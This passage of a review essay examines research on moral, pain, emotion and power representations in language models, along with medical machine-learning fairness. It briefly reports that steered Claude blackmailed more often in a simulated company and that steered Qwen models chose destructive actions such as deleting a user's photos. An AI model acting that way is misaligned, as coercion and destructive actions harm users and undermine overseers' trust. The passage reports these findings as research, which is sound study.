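### Moral foundations theory

Two studies from 2026 look for moral directions using categories from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues developed. According to the theory, human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, each of which evolved in response to a different problem. The usual concerns and their opposites are care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Later lists also include liberty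 and oppression.

The theory also classes care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" ones, because they hold groups together. Not all psychologists accept such a list. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgements are based largely on perceived harm.

### Directions from vignettes, tested on Reddit

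In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked whether models have an organised internal moral structure or only reproduce moral phrases from their training data. They write that Schramowski and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that language models arrange moral judgements internally in ways consistent with people's sense of right and wrong. Yu, Yi and colleagues examined seven openly available models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions, making 14 in all.

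The researchers built their directions from one-sentence vignettes. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The team started from a standard collection and had GPT-5 mini write more until each category had over 200. Human experts then reviewed the vignettes. A control category, social norms, contains breaches of convention that are not immoral. For each foundation at each layer, the team computed the direction by taking the average vector for that foundation's vignettes and subtracting the average for the social-norm vignettes.

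Yu and colleagues then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled with the moral concern each one expresses. This test is reasonably hard because the posts were not used to build the directions and are messier than vignettes. In all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, the labelled posts scored higher than non-moral ones at the layer the team selected. Base models are trained only to predict text, so the separation must come from that training.

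However, the separation is often slight. The paper's minimums are an AUC above 0.55 and Cohen's *d* above 0.15. An AUC of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0.15, two bell curves of equal width overlap by about 94%. The median AUC across the base models was 0.61 for authority, the most separable foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the least separable. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.66.

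Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation. For each combination, the team picks the layer with the widest separation and reports its result on the same posts, ignoring layers where the labelled posts scored lower than the others. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, about a third of layers had this reversed order. Choosing the layer on half the posts and scoring the other half would have been fairer. Because moral and non-moral posts also differ in topic and style, an arbitrary direction might separate them a little at some layer, so the weakest of the 35 results provide little evidence.

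The team checked for mood with a tool that rates the sentiment of words. On average, the loyalty vignettes scored more positive than the social norms and the authority vignettes more negative, so a single direction for unpleasantness cannot account for all five foundations, though it could still contribute to some. The tool could also miss unpleasantness that is not in any particular word, as in a care vignette where a man snickers as he passes a bald cancer patient.

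### What the features respond to

Public sparse autoencoders exist for four of the 14 models. The one for the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B represents vectors of 4,096 numbers using about 131,000 features, only 64 of which can be active for each token. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues took the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to the foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described what activated these features, and people checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

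The team reports that some features in this model separate physical suffering from emotional distress, but the published list of features supports only half of this claim. One feature responds to graphic accounts of suffering, including a rabbit being eaten alive by maggots. The feature the team cites for emotional distress is listed as "organizational management systems, methods, and processes", and no other description in the list fits. The mismatch may come from a mistyped number, but for now the distinction is poorly documented.

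The features listed under fairness are also surprising, because none responds specifically to someone being treated unfairly. The same model has two, one that responds to discussions of how strong the evidence in medical studies is and another that responds to laws, policies and institutional decisions. The only one listed for Qwen2.5-7B concerns the duties of businesses. The list includes only features that GPT-5.1 could label with some confidence, so a better one may exist, but closeness to the fairness direction has not been a good way to find it.

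### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them to the models' vectors while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire, rating each item from 1 to 5. The added vector was never longer than 20% of the usual length of vectors at that layer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five foundations, the rating for the matching foundation rose steadily as the team added more of the direction, and fell as they subtracted it. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the steering had not simply damaged the models.

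The result of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems. The team tried every layer and, among those where the response was close to a straight line, kept the one with the steepest rise. Small changes inside a network usually cause roughly proportional changes in its output, so a random direction would also tend to give a straight line, rising at some layers and falling at others. With dozens of layers to choose from, many random directions could pass the same test. The team reports no comparison with random directions. Higher ratings on the care items also don't show that the direction is related to care, because a direction that raised all of a model's ratings would have the same effect.

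A second experiment deals with some of these problems. The team built a direction running from the authority vignettes to the care vignettes and used the first questionnaire to choose the layer. They then gave the models a different questionnaire, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, and corrected the scores for any general tendency to rate things highly. If the direction represents the difference between authority and care, pushing the models towards care should raise their scores for benevolence and lower those for tradition and conformity. The scores moved as predicted in 76% of 84 results, compared with about half expected by chance. This is decent evidence, although the 84 results are not independent, because some of the scores are averages of others. When the models placed themselves between liberal and conservative, only four of the 14 moved as predicted.

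Steering with the sum of ten sparse autoencoder features had a larger effect than steering with the difference of means in 17 of the 20 combinations tried. It also lowered one model's score on the knowledge test by about 3.5 points.

### Six foundations in three small models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate linear probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. Each probe had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and eight for testing. Each pair has a morally loaded sentence and a neutral one with the same topic and similar length and grammar, which should stop the probe from learning the topic alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from hand-written examples. The paper covers three OLMo models from the American institute Ai2, with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters.

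The probes were nearly perfect, but each accuracy figure depends on only 16 test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that even 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The probes also did well at the first layer, where a model has had little opportunity to combine the words of a sentence, so much of their accuracy probably comes from individual words.

Reblitz-Richardson is mainly interested in the angles between the six directions. If all six pointed nearly the same way, the model would be registering only that a text was morally loaded, while right angles between them all would mean the foundations had nothing in common. In the small dense model, the average cosine was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson then built directions in the same way for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality. Their average cosine was 0.013, almost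 exactly a right angle.

The matched neutral sentences were essential. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between their directions rose to 0.53, because all six directions pointed away from the same sentences. A study that used only the shared set could have mistaken this similarity for a deep connection between the concepts.

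So the moral foundations share something in this model that tense and grammaticality do not, but it is less clear whether that something is moral. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional charge, and did not test sentences that are emotional but not moral, which would settle this. The six foundations are also varieties of one subject, while tense and sentiment are not. Directions for six sports might well have a positive average cosine for the same reason.

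Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, with 20 examples for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The probes averaged 94.2% accuracy, but they only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences. Each probe was tested on about four examples, and the average uses the result from each probe's best layer. A probe could score well even if the model didn't represent the conflict between care and authority in the nurse's case, let alone which should prevail.

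Some evidence suggests that the dilemma directions are related to the foundations involved. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction (measured as squared length) lies in the plane of the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes of foundations not involved in the dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that much of the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself, but elsewhere in the paper attributes the remainder to a difference in style, because the dilemmas are small stories and the original sentences are plain statements. Deciding between the two explanations would require stories without a conflict.

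Another check in the paper shows how much a direction depends on the sentences used to build it. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the six directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Random directions in a space this large would rarely reach even 0.07, so the two sets have something in common, but the two authority directions are still 86 degrees apart. An average of five vignettes is noisy, but until larger samples agree better, it is misleading to speak of *the* authority direction in a model.

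The original directions carried over fairly well to the dilemmas, scoring the moral text higher than its neutral twin in more than 90% of pairs. With the original cut-off between moral and neutral, however, accuracy was only 61.3% in the smaller dense model and 54% in the larger. Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing and adding directions, and the models' continuations changed in the expected ways. Reblitz-Richardson again did not test random directions for comparison, and calls these results preliminary.

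### Does the structure match the psychology?

Yu and colleagues found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models they studied, whereas moral foundations theory places it closer to care. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, and sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the two groups either, but the statistical test could not have detected them. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, the *p*-value would have been 0.10, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The lowest *p*-value in the small dense model was 0.40. The cosines themselves, which the paper gives for three layers of that model, are more informative.

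| Pair of foundations | First layer | Layer 7 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and care | 0.148 | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.224 | 0.292 | 0.278 |
| Loyalty and authority | 0.264 | 0.329 | 0.415 |
| Liberty and authority | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.393 |
| Care and sanctity | 0.201 | 0.229 | 0.195 |

Fairness is again closer to authority than to care, though only slightly at the later layers, and loyalty is again close to authority. The two studies used different models, sentences and methods, so their agreement is some evidence for these patterns. They disagree about sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson describes care and sanctity as the most regular pairing across layers, but care is closer to another foundation at each of the three layers in the table.

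Yu and colleagues suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority are grouped together because training rewards compliance. Training to follow instructions can't be the whole explanation, since fairness is also nearer to authority in six of the seven base models. A simpler possibility is that people write about fairness and authority together, since both subjects involve rules and the referees, teachers and bosses who enforce them. Reblitz-Richardson also thinks the structure reflects the statistics of the training text.

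Yu and colleagues also count the separate directions as support for psychologists who believe in several moral foundations, against those who reduce morality to harm. This does not follow, because a model could have separate directions for theft, assault and fraud even if all three were wrong only because they harm people.

Liberty is the foundation most closely related to power. Its nearest neighbour at all three layers is authority, which the theory places in the opposite group. One would expect this if the directions follow subject matter, because an account of oppression has to mention whoever is in charge. The probes compared loaded sentences with neutral ones, so they did not test whether the model can tell a legitimate order from an oppressive one.

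### Fairness and justice

Of the five claims, these studies best support the second, that a system carries the information inside. The models carry information about which moral concern a text expresses, but in a form that generalises weakly to new kinds of text. The studies also give some support to the third claim, that the system uses the information, mainly through the experiment with Schwartz's values. Neither study tests the first claim, because neither compares a model's verdicts on cases with those of competent judges. A direction that detects posts labelled "fairness" does not necessarily detect unfair treatment, since such a post may be a complaint with no merit.

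The fairness in these studies is also narrower than justice. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to interpret features, their definition of fairness included justice and rights, with fraud, exploitation and cheating as the opposites. But the direction comes from the vignettes, and the fairness vignettes average 13 words and describe something an onlooker could see. A vignette that short can show somebody cheating at cards, but it can't explain how the housing market, the two-year wait for a subsidy and the customary deposit together leave Sandy without a home, even though nobody in her story cheats.

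The vignettes also deliberately leave out some kinds of wrong. The instructions for writing new vignettes about emotional harm rule out authority roles and tell the model to avoid hierarchical relationships, so that the foundations stay distinct. That makes sense in an experiment about separating categories, but it excludes cases like a landlord who humiliates a tenant because he knows she can't afford to move.

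Psychologists have recently divided fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions. Yu and colleagues averaged the two when they scored the questionnaire. Someone who cares most about proportionality may think Sandy is getting the housing her wages will pay for, while someone who cares most about equality will object that a full-time worker and her children have nowhere to live. Steering that made a model "fairer" by this measure could have moved it towards either view.

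## Can a model recognise suffering?

People disagree about what fairness requires, but a judgement that someone is suffering can be plainly right or wrong, even if it is hard to check. "Recognising" suffering might mean detecting that someone suffers, being in a state that works like pain, or understanding why suffering is bad, and each of these can occur without the others. A nurse can tell that a patient is in pain without being in pain herself, while a newborn baby can be in pain without recognising pain in anybody. A torturer may be very good at detecting suffering and see no reason to prevent it. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could fully understand suffering without having suffered, but researchers can test how well a model detects it without settling that dispute.

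### A pain direction in 25 models

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 openly available language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They use "pain" broadly to include grief and humiliation. They avoid the word "suffering" because it seems to imply conscious experience, which they do not claim to have found.

The main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: bodily pain, grief and loss, humiliation or exclusion, being forced to act against one's values, and sustained confusion or repeated failure. The other five are controls, most of which share one property with pain: threats that have not yet done harm, anger and disgust, bad states of affairs (such as decay or taxes), painless bodily sensations (such as the weight of a blanket), and neutral statements (such as "The train enters the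 station").

The team added "I feel:" to each sentence and took the model's vector at the colon. They subtracted the controls' mean vector from the pain sentences' mean vector, then removed the components along which the controls varied most. The resulting direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.93 to 1.00 on naturally worded sentences, depending on the model, and 0.87 to 0.98 on sentences built from a rigid template. On naturally worded sentences left out of the calculation, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.91 to 1.00. Results differed little between small and large models, or between models trained only to predict text and those trained further to follow instructions.

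These figures are far higher than those Yu and colleagues obtained for moral foundations in Reddit posts, but the test was much easier because the researchers chose every sentence to fit a category. Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the exercise with older systems that give each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. Averaging the vectors of the words in each sentence gave an AUC between 0.84 and 0.88, so vocabulary alone can produce much of the separation. Sandy's story would be a harder case because it has almost no words for feelings.

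A direction could also pass this test by responding to injury rather than pain. To check, the team wrote sentences that describe an injury but state that the person feels no pain. The pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the average of the main dataset, while these "numb" sentences scored between 0.4 below it and 0.3 above. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the other controls. The direction therefore responds mostly to pain and slightly to injury. Because the numb sentences state that the person feels no pain, they do not show whether a model could infer this, for example from a story about a patient who watches a surgeon operate on her hand under local anaesthetic.

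The pain direction may also partly represent unpleasantness in general. Its average cosine with the direction for negative emotion was only 0.21, but the team had subtracted controls that included the negative-emotion sentences, which almost guarantees a low figure. When they built both directions by comparison with the same neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.77, which means that roughly 60% of the pain direction's squared length lies along the negative-emotion direction. The rest is specific enough to distinguish pain from anger or fear, but these models still represent pain as related to other bad states.

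### Features with the wrong label

Before looking for a direction, Tagliabue and colleagues tried existing sparse autoencoders for three models, using features that already had published labels. They kept the 110 features that most consistently distinguished pain sentences from controls, but none tracked pain reliably. Most responded to emotional expression in general, to anything negative, or to injury, escape and recovery. Of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one activated, and only in one or two of the 15 comparisons. None of the seven activated when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" in front of the pain sentences.

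The models had the information, however. When the team let them continue the 20 sentences about physical pain, all three began every continuation with the word "Pain". The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may not have captured it. Either way, a company monitoring a chatbot for signs of suffering could not safely rely on searching a list of features for the word and watching the matches.

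### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

To find out whose pain the direction tracks, the researchers wrote 420 short conversations. In 220 of them, a user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, or threatening to shut it down. In 100, the user is suffering from physical pain, grief, abuse, shock or a psychological crisis. The remaining 100 are ordinary exchanges. The researchers recorded the model's vector just before it replied. The values in the table are in standard deviations from the average over all 420 conversations.

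| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User suffering | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

In all 25 models, harm to the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. Users with a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone had the lowest average of any category, −1.43, below people making small talk. On the fear and negative emotion directions, the user's suffering scored higher than harm to the model, though only slightly for negative emotion.

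Anyone who used the pain direction to find users in distress would therefore get the answer backwards. The models still seem to register the distress, because the directions for fear and negative emotion both put suffering users more than one standard deviation above ordinary ones. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote their original sentences in the third person, so that "he" or "she" was in pain, the pain direction still separated them from third-person controls with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98. Third-person sentences scored lower overall than sentences about "I".

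This is roughly what good detection requires, because a system that notices other people's pain has to keep track of whose pain it is, as a nurse does. But the fear and negative-emotion directions would be crude detectors. Threats to shut the model down also scored high on fear (+0.70), so a high score does not show that the user is the one in trouble.

### Whose pain does the direction track?

The conversations in which the model is harmed contain hostility and pressure, while those in which the user is harmed contain illness and loss, so they differ in more than who is harmed. In a follow-up, Tagliabue and colleagues had users insult themselves instead of the model, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". Scores on the pain direction then rose only about half as far above those for ordinary conversation. So the target of an insult matters as well as its wording, although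 a user who berates himself may also sound as if he is suffering, which by itself lowers the score.

Another follow-up makes it doubtful that the direction is specific to the model. The researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line and the user was about to reply. Harm aimed at the user then scored +0.46, and the assistant's own suffering scored −0.52. Telling the model that it was a nurse or a talking teapot made little difference. The direction may therefore follow whoever is due to speak next, which in an ordinary chat is always the model at the point where the researchers measured.

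Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, retested the claim using the same wording for different targets. He presented each of 20 insults and threats as addressed to the assistant, as about to be said to a coworker, or as said to the user by a partner, and compared each version with neutral requests framed in the same way. At the late layer where he had built the direction, insults to the assistant raised the score in all three models he tested, but the same insults to the coworker or the user raised it more.

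Ferrara then rebuilt the direction separately at each layer. Harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in 3 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, mostly early or middle layers. In the late layers, harm to other people scored higher. The contrast between harm to the assistant and harm to other people is therefore much less general than the first set of conversations suggested, though Ferrara tested insults, not users describing their own illness or grief.

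He also built a pain direction from third-person sentences. Its cosine with the first-person direction was between 0.63 and 0.73, and a probe trained on either kind of sentence detected pain in the other with an AUC of at least 0.93. But first-person pain moved the score about twice as far from the controls as third-person pain did. The simplest reading of both studies is that these models have one broad representation of pain, covering oneself and others, and some information about who is in pain. The results are good evidence that a model carries the information needed to detect suffering in others when short sentences make the pain fairly obvious. Neither study tested long accounts in which a reader has to infer the suffering from circumstances.

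### A state that works like pain

Representing pain is different from being in pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to fine-tuned Qwen models, the models chose destructive options, such as deleting a user's photos, far more often. But they did not seek relief, which animals in pain often do.

Ferrara tested whether a model in this condition could report it. He added the direction to three models while they answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Because the direction alters what a model writes, a model could guess the right answer by rereading its own words, so he also asked after removing the direction and leaving only the altered text. The two smaller models, one of which he tested in two versions, gave 52,920 reports. Having the direction present raised their rate of correct answers by less than 2.5 percentage points in 106 of 108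 conditions involving pain, sadness or fear. The largest model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

But a linear probe applied at the point where the model was about to answer distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After Ferrara trained the smaller models to name the state, they also did so correctly on every new task. The information was present but the models had not used it in their reports, so a chatbot's statement that it feels nothing is poor evidence about its internal state. The state could still be a representation of pain that the researchers have amplified, rather than pain itself.

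In one comparison, Ferrara gave the altered model's answers to an unaltered copy and presented them as somebody else's writing. At the highest strength of alteration, the copy judged that the writing expressed pain in between 15% and 79% of trials, depending on the version of the model. The 79% came from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that named pain in only 2.2% of trials when Ferrara altered it and asked about its own state. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because at that strength the altered models often wrote streams of self-reproach instead of usable answers. Still, a model evidently doesn't need to be able to report a state of its own to recognise signs of it in a text.

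### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, have studied a wider range of emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) summarises and criticises their work. Sofroniew's team found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations vary with the emotional tone of a conversation and affect what the model does. In a simulated company, for example, strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%.

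Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning states that play a role like emotions do, whether or not the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this goes too far. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no such reorganisation in Claude. They also point out that brain-imaging studies have not found a fixed pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent internal pattern for "fear" looks to them more like knowledge of a concept than an emotion.

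The argument from brain imaging is a weaker reason to doubt that Claude has anything like fear than Goldenberg and Gross's point about attention and action. They accept that a crowd can have a collective emotion without having a single brain, so it is unclear why a machine's emotions should have to vary as brain activity does.

Neither argument counts against a model's ability to detect suffering. Goldenberg and Gross accept that the model detects emotional significance flexibly and has learned to represent emotional concepts. To detect that a user is desperate, a system needs a representation of desperation that responds to the right conversations, but it does not need to be desperate itself. The evidence lacks a comparison with how the people in those conversations felt. The experiments on pain have a similar gap, because the researchers decided which sentences described pain and had no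 sufferer's own account to check the models against.

### Knee pain that X-ray grades missed

Medical researchers can ask patients how much pain they feel. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a system that Pierson and colleagues built in 2021 to study pain from osteoarthritis, a disease in which joints deteriorate. In the United States, Black patients and patients with less money or education report more knee pain than others, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the usual measure of severity.

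Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that some people had wondered whether the additional pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. Another possibility was that the grade leaves out some damage that causes pain. Its inventors developed it in the mid-twentieth century among white people in Britain, whose lives and work may have affected their knees differently.

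Pierson's team used records from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the team trained a neural network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295. The network used an X-ray of a knee to predict the patient's own pain score for that knee. The score came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the leg.

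The network predicted these scores 61% better than the traditional measures did, according to *Assessing Pain Research*. Its predictions also accounted for 43% of the difference in reported pain between Black patients and others, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades. Suppose that Black patients report pain 10 points worse on average. Comparing only patients whose X-rays have the same grade would reduce the gap to 9.1 points, while comparing only patients for whom the network predicts the same pain would reduce it to 5.7.

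The network had only the X-ray, so some of the pain that the grade failed to explain must correspond to something in the image. Pierson and colleagues infer that much of this pain comes from the knee itself. That is the most natural explanation, but a network can use anything in an image that tends to accompany pain, and Grote and Keeling point out that it is hard to tell which features this one used. The network left more than half of the racial gap unexplained, and the study cannot show how much of the remainder comes from stress, hard physical work or damage that does not appear on an X-ray.

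The result matters for treatment because doctors rely on the X-ray grade when they decide whether to offer surgery. Grote and Keeling suggest that a better measure could make more Black patients eligible for surgery, when they might otherwise be given opioids. Networks trained without Black patients, or without patients who had lower incomes or less education, did worse than networks trained on equally large groups that included them.

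The network predicts only how much a knee hurts. It could give the same score to a retired man who hardly minds the pain and to a warehouse worker who is about to lose her job because of it. But it detected suffering that trained people had missed in the same images.

### Cost in place of need

Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy instead. Pierson's network learned from patients' own answers to a pain questionnaire, which is a fairly close proxy for pain. In a 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a system for allocating health care that used a much worse proxy. It used patients' predicted costs to estimate how much care they needed, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients.

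Suppose two patients are equally ill, and treating either of them fully would cost $10,000 a year. One gets all the treatment she needs. The other lives far from a clinic and can't easily take time off work, so he gets only 60% of what he needs. A system that predicted costs perfectly would give her a score of $10,000 and him a score of $6,000. If a programme of extra care accepts everyone above $8,000, it will accept her and reject him. To get in, he would have to be ill enough to need more than $13,300 of treatment.

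The mistake in this example is treating cost as need. The predictions are already perfect, so more data or a larger network would not help. Untreated illness usually causes more pain, so the patient with the lower score may well be suffering more.

Pierson's network could have gone wrong in a similar way. If the team had used the radiologists' grade as the only label, a perfectly trained network would have reproduced the grade, including its omissions. The X-rays contained the additional information, but training would not have rewarded the network for finding it. Using doctors' estimates of their patients' pain might have been worse. Grote and Keeling cite research showing that clinicians wrongly believe Black people are less sensitive to pain, and a network trained on such estimates could learn to repeat the error.

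Asking the people concerned is usually the best way to avoid this, but it has limits too. Patients who have lived with pain for years may come to rate it as normal, and some people can't answer a questionnaire at all. A developer building a system to recognise suffering in housing cases could ask tenants like Sandy how they are coping, and would probably learn things that court records leave out. The tenants' labels would still leave out their children unless someone asked the children too.

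## Can a model tell who has power over whom?

Asking people is a less reliable way to learn who has power over them than to learn whether they are in pain. A tenant with a bad knee knows that it hurts, but she may not know that her landlord could end her tenancy next month, and if he is friendly she has little reason to find out. Theorists also disagree about what power is, and a machine would need different evidence depending on which of them is right.

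### Definitions of power

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), the political scientist Robert Dahl similarly held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. By 2005 he had come to think of power as a capacity, which its holder may never use.

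Michel Foucault thought that power runs through everyday practices instead of belonging to a ruling class, and that it exists only when people exercise it. Young agreed with him on the last point, but by action she meant continuing social processes, which in housing would include collecting rents and enforcing leases. So even if power exists only in action, the actions that give a landlord power over a tenant may take place in a court or a bank, and he may never mention them to her.

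*The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) summarises a scheme by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven that classifies power by its source. A landlord who threatens eviction uses coercive power, and one who offers a month's free rent uses reward power. Legitimate power comes from a position that society accepts, expert power from knowledge, and referent power from admiration or loyalty. Raven later added informational power, which comes from controlling what other people know.

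### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive the idea of domination, which he traces to ancient Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, he recalls a Roman image of a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. The slave might spend every day as he pleases, but only because his master lets him. Prospect's *Just Freedom* recounts Pettit's similar example of a wife called Nora, whose husband, Torvald, has tremendous power over her. Pettit thinks Nora is not free, even though Torvald denies her nothing and never interferes with her choices.

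According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), one person interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination requires only the unchecked power to do these things, so if a boss could fire an employee for speaking freely about politics at election time, she does so with his permission.

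The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses the objection that counting unused power makes domination far too common. A gentle giant could overpower most people he meets, and a devoted carer could push her patient down the stairs. Marilyn Friedman proposed counting only actual or attempted interference. That would make domination much easier to detect, but a woman who avoids her husband's anger by constantly flattering him would no longer count as dominated.

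A better reply is to count only what people can do without risking punishment. The giant would go to prison for assault, so he does not have the kind of power that worries Pettit. But then nobody can tell whether one person dominates another without knowing which laws and social norms protect the weaker one, and people seldom mention those in conversation.

Pettit's standard of adequate protection is that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Because the standard depends on whether they have good reason, we can't detect domination by watching who looks away. A brave tenant may defy a landlord who could ruin her, while a timid one defers to a neighbour with no power over him. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks politics should be concerned with subordination instead of domination. On Pettit's reading, subordination requires that the stronger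 party exercise or welcome the power, or that the weaker party submit to it. People express subordination in orders, fear or gratitude, so it should be easier to find in a record than domination.

### Why a record can leave power out

Suppose two landlords send their tenants identical polite letters that mention neither the lease nor the law, but only one landlord needs a judge's permission to evict. A model that receives only the letters must treat the two cases alike, however large or well trained it is.

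Real records would differ a little. Suppose we have 200 files, half from landlords with unchecked power and half from landlords whose tenants have strong legal protection. Threats appear in ten files of the first kind and two of the second, and the files are otherwise alike. A program's best strategy is to assume that a landlord has unchecked power only if his file contains a threat. It would classify 108 of the 200 files correctly, or 54%, but miss 90 of the 100 landlords with unchecked power. The most powerful landlord's file may even show the least conflict, because a tenant who fears eviction pays early and doesn't complain about the damp.

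Evidence that one person has power over another may also be in records about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker whose boss has never threatened her, but who does whatever he says because she has watched him fire others. A record of their dealings would contain only his instructions and her cheerful compliance.

Even a record of open force can mislead a model about who has power. Dorothea Gädeke's work on muggers suggests the case of a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. The escaped man is in control during the robbery, but the law treats him as property and anyone may hunt him down. On Gädeke's view he is still the dominated one, so a model that judged power by who gives the orders would get this case wrong.

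Language models have the advantage of training on a great deal of text about landlords, bosses and slavery. From the word "landlord" alone, a model could guess that one person can probably evict the other, and it would usually be right. To test whether the model can do more than guess from job titles, a researcher would need cases where the person who usually has power does not.

### A hundred film scenes

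Atif and colleagues tested whether models can judge power in dialogue, using 38 scenes from French films and 62 from Egyptian films in Arabic. They chose films about everyday life and left out science fiction and action. For each language, two native speakers labelled every scene independently, giving 15,836 labels in all. The labels cover the characters' age, gender and social class, their relationships, and the kinds of power they have. For each pair of speakers, the annotators also judged whether one had more power than the other. Six models then did the same task. Four received only text, which included the dialogue, summaries of the scene and the story so far, and definitions of the labels. The other two also received video.

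The researchers measured agreement on power differences with a statistic called Gwet's AC2, which corrects for agreement by chance. In its simplest form, the calculation is

*score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two people agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 30% by chance, they score (0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.57. The full version also gives partial credit for near misses. In the table, the human figures show how much the two annotators agreed with each other, and the model figures show how much the four text-only models agreed with the human labels.

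| Judgement | French, humans | French, models | Arabic, humans | Arabic, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.98 | 0.71–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Relationship, such as boss or parent | 0.78 | 0.52–0.74 | 0.85 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Difference in social status | 0.53 | 0.12–0.40 | 0.83 | 0.40–0.71 |
| Difference in power | 0.57 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.44 | 0.08–0.23 |

Several models matched people in identifying gender, with three of the six scoring at least 0.97 in French and all six doing so in Arabic. The best text-only models named relationships almost as consistently as people did. But although they could identify one character as another's boss or mother, they did not come close to the annotators' judgements of who had more power in the scene. In the Egyptian films, models and annotators alike agreed far more about social status than about power, so the two judgements are not interchangeable.

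Part of the gap may arise because the annotators could watch the scenes and four of the models could not. A raised voice or a lowered head can show who is in charge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on power with video as with text alone: 0.33 against 0.32 in French, and 0.20 against 0.23 in Arabic. But both video models gave usable answers for only 55.7% of the material, and Gemini often skipped scenes with children, so it's unclear from these scores whether video helps.

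### When the annotators disagree

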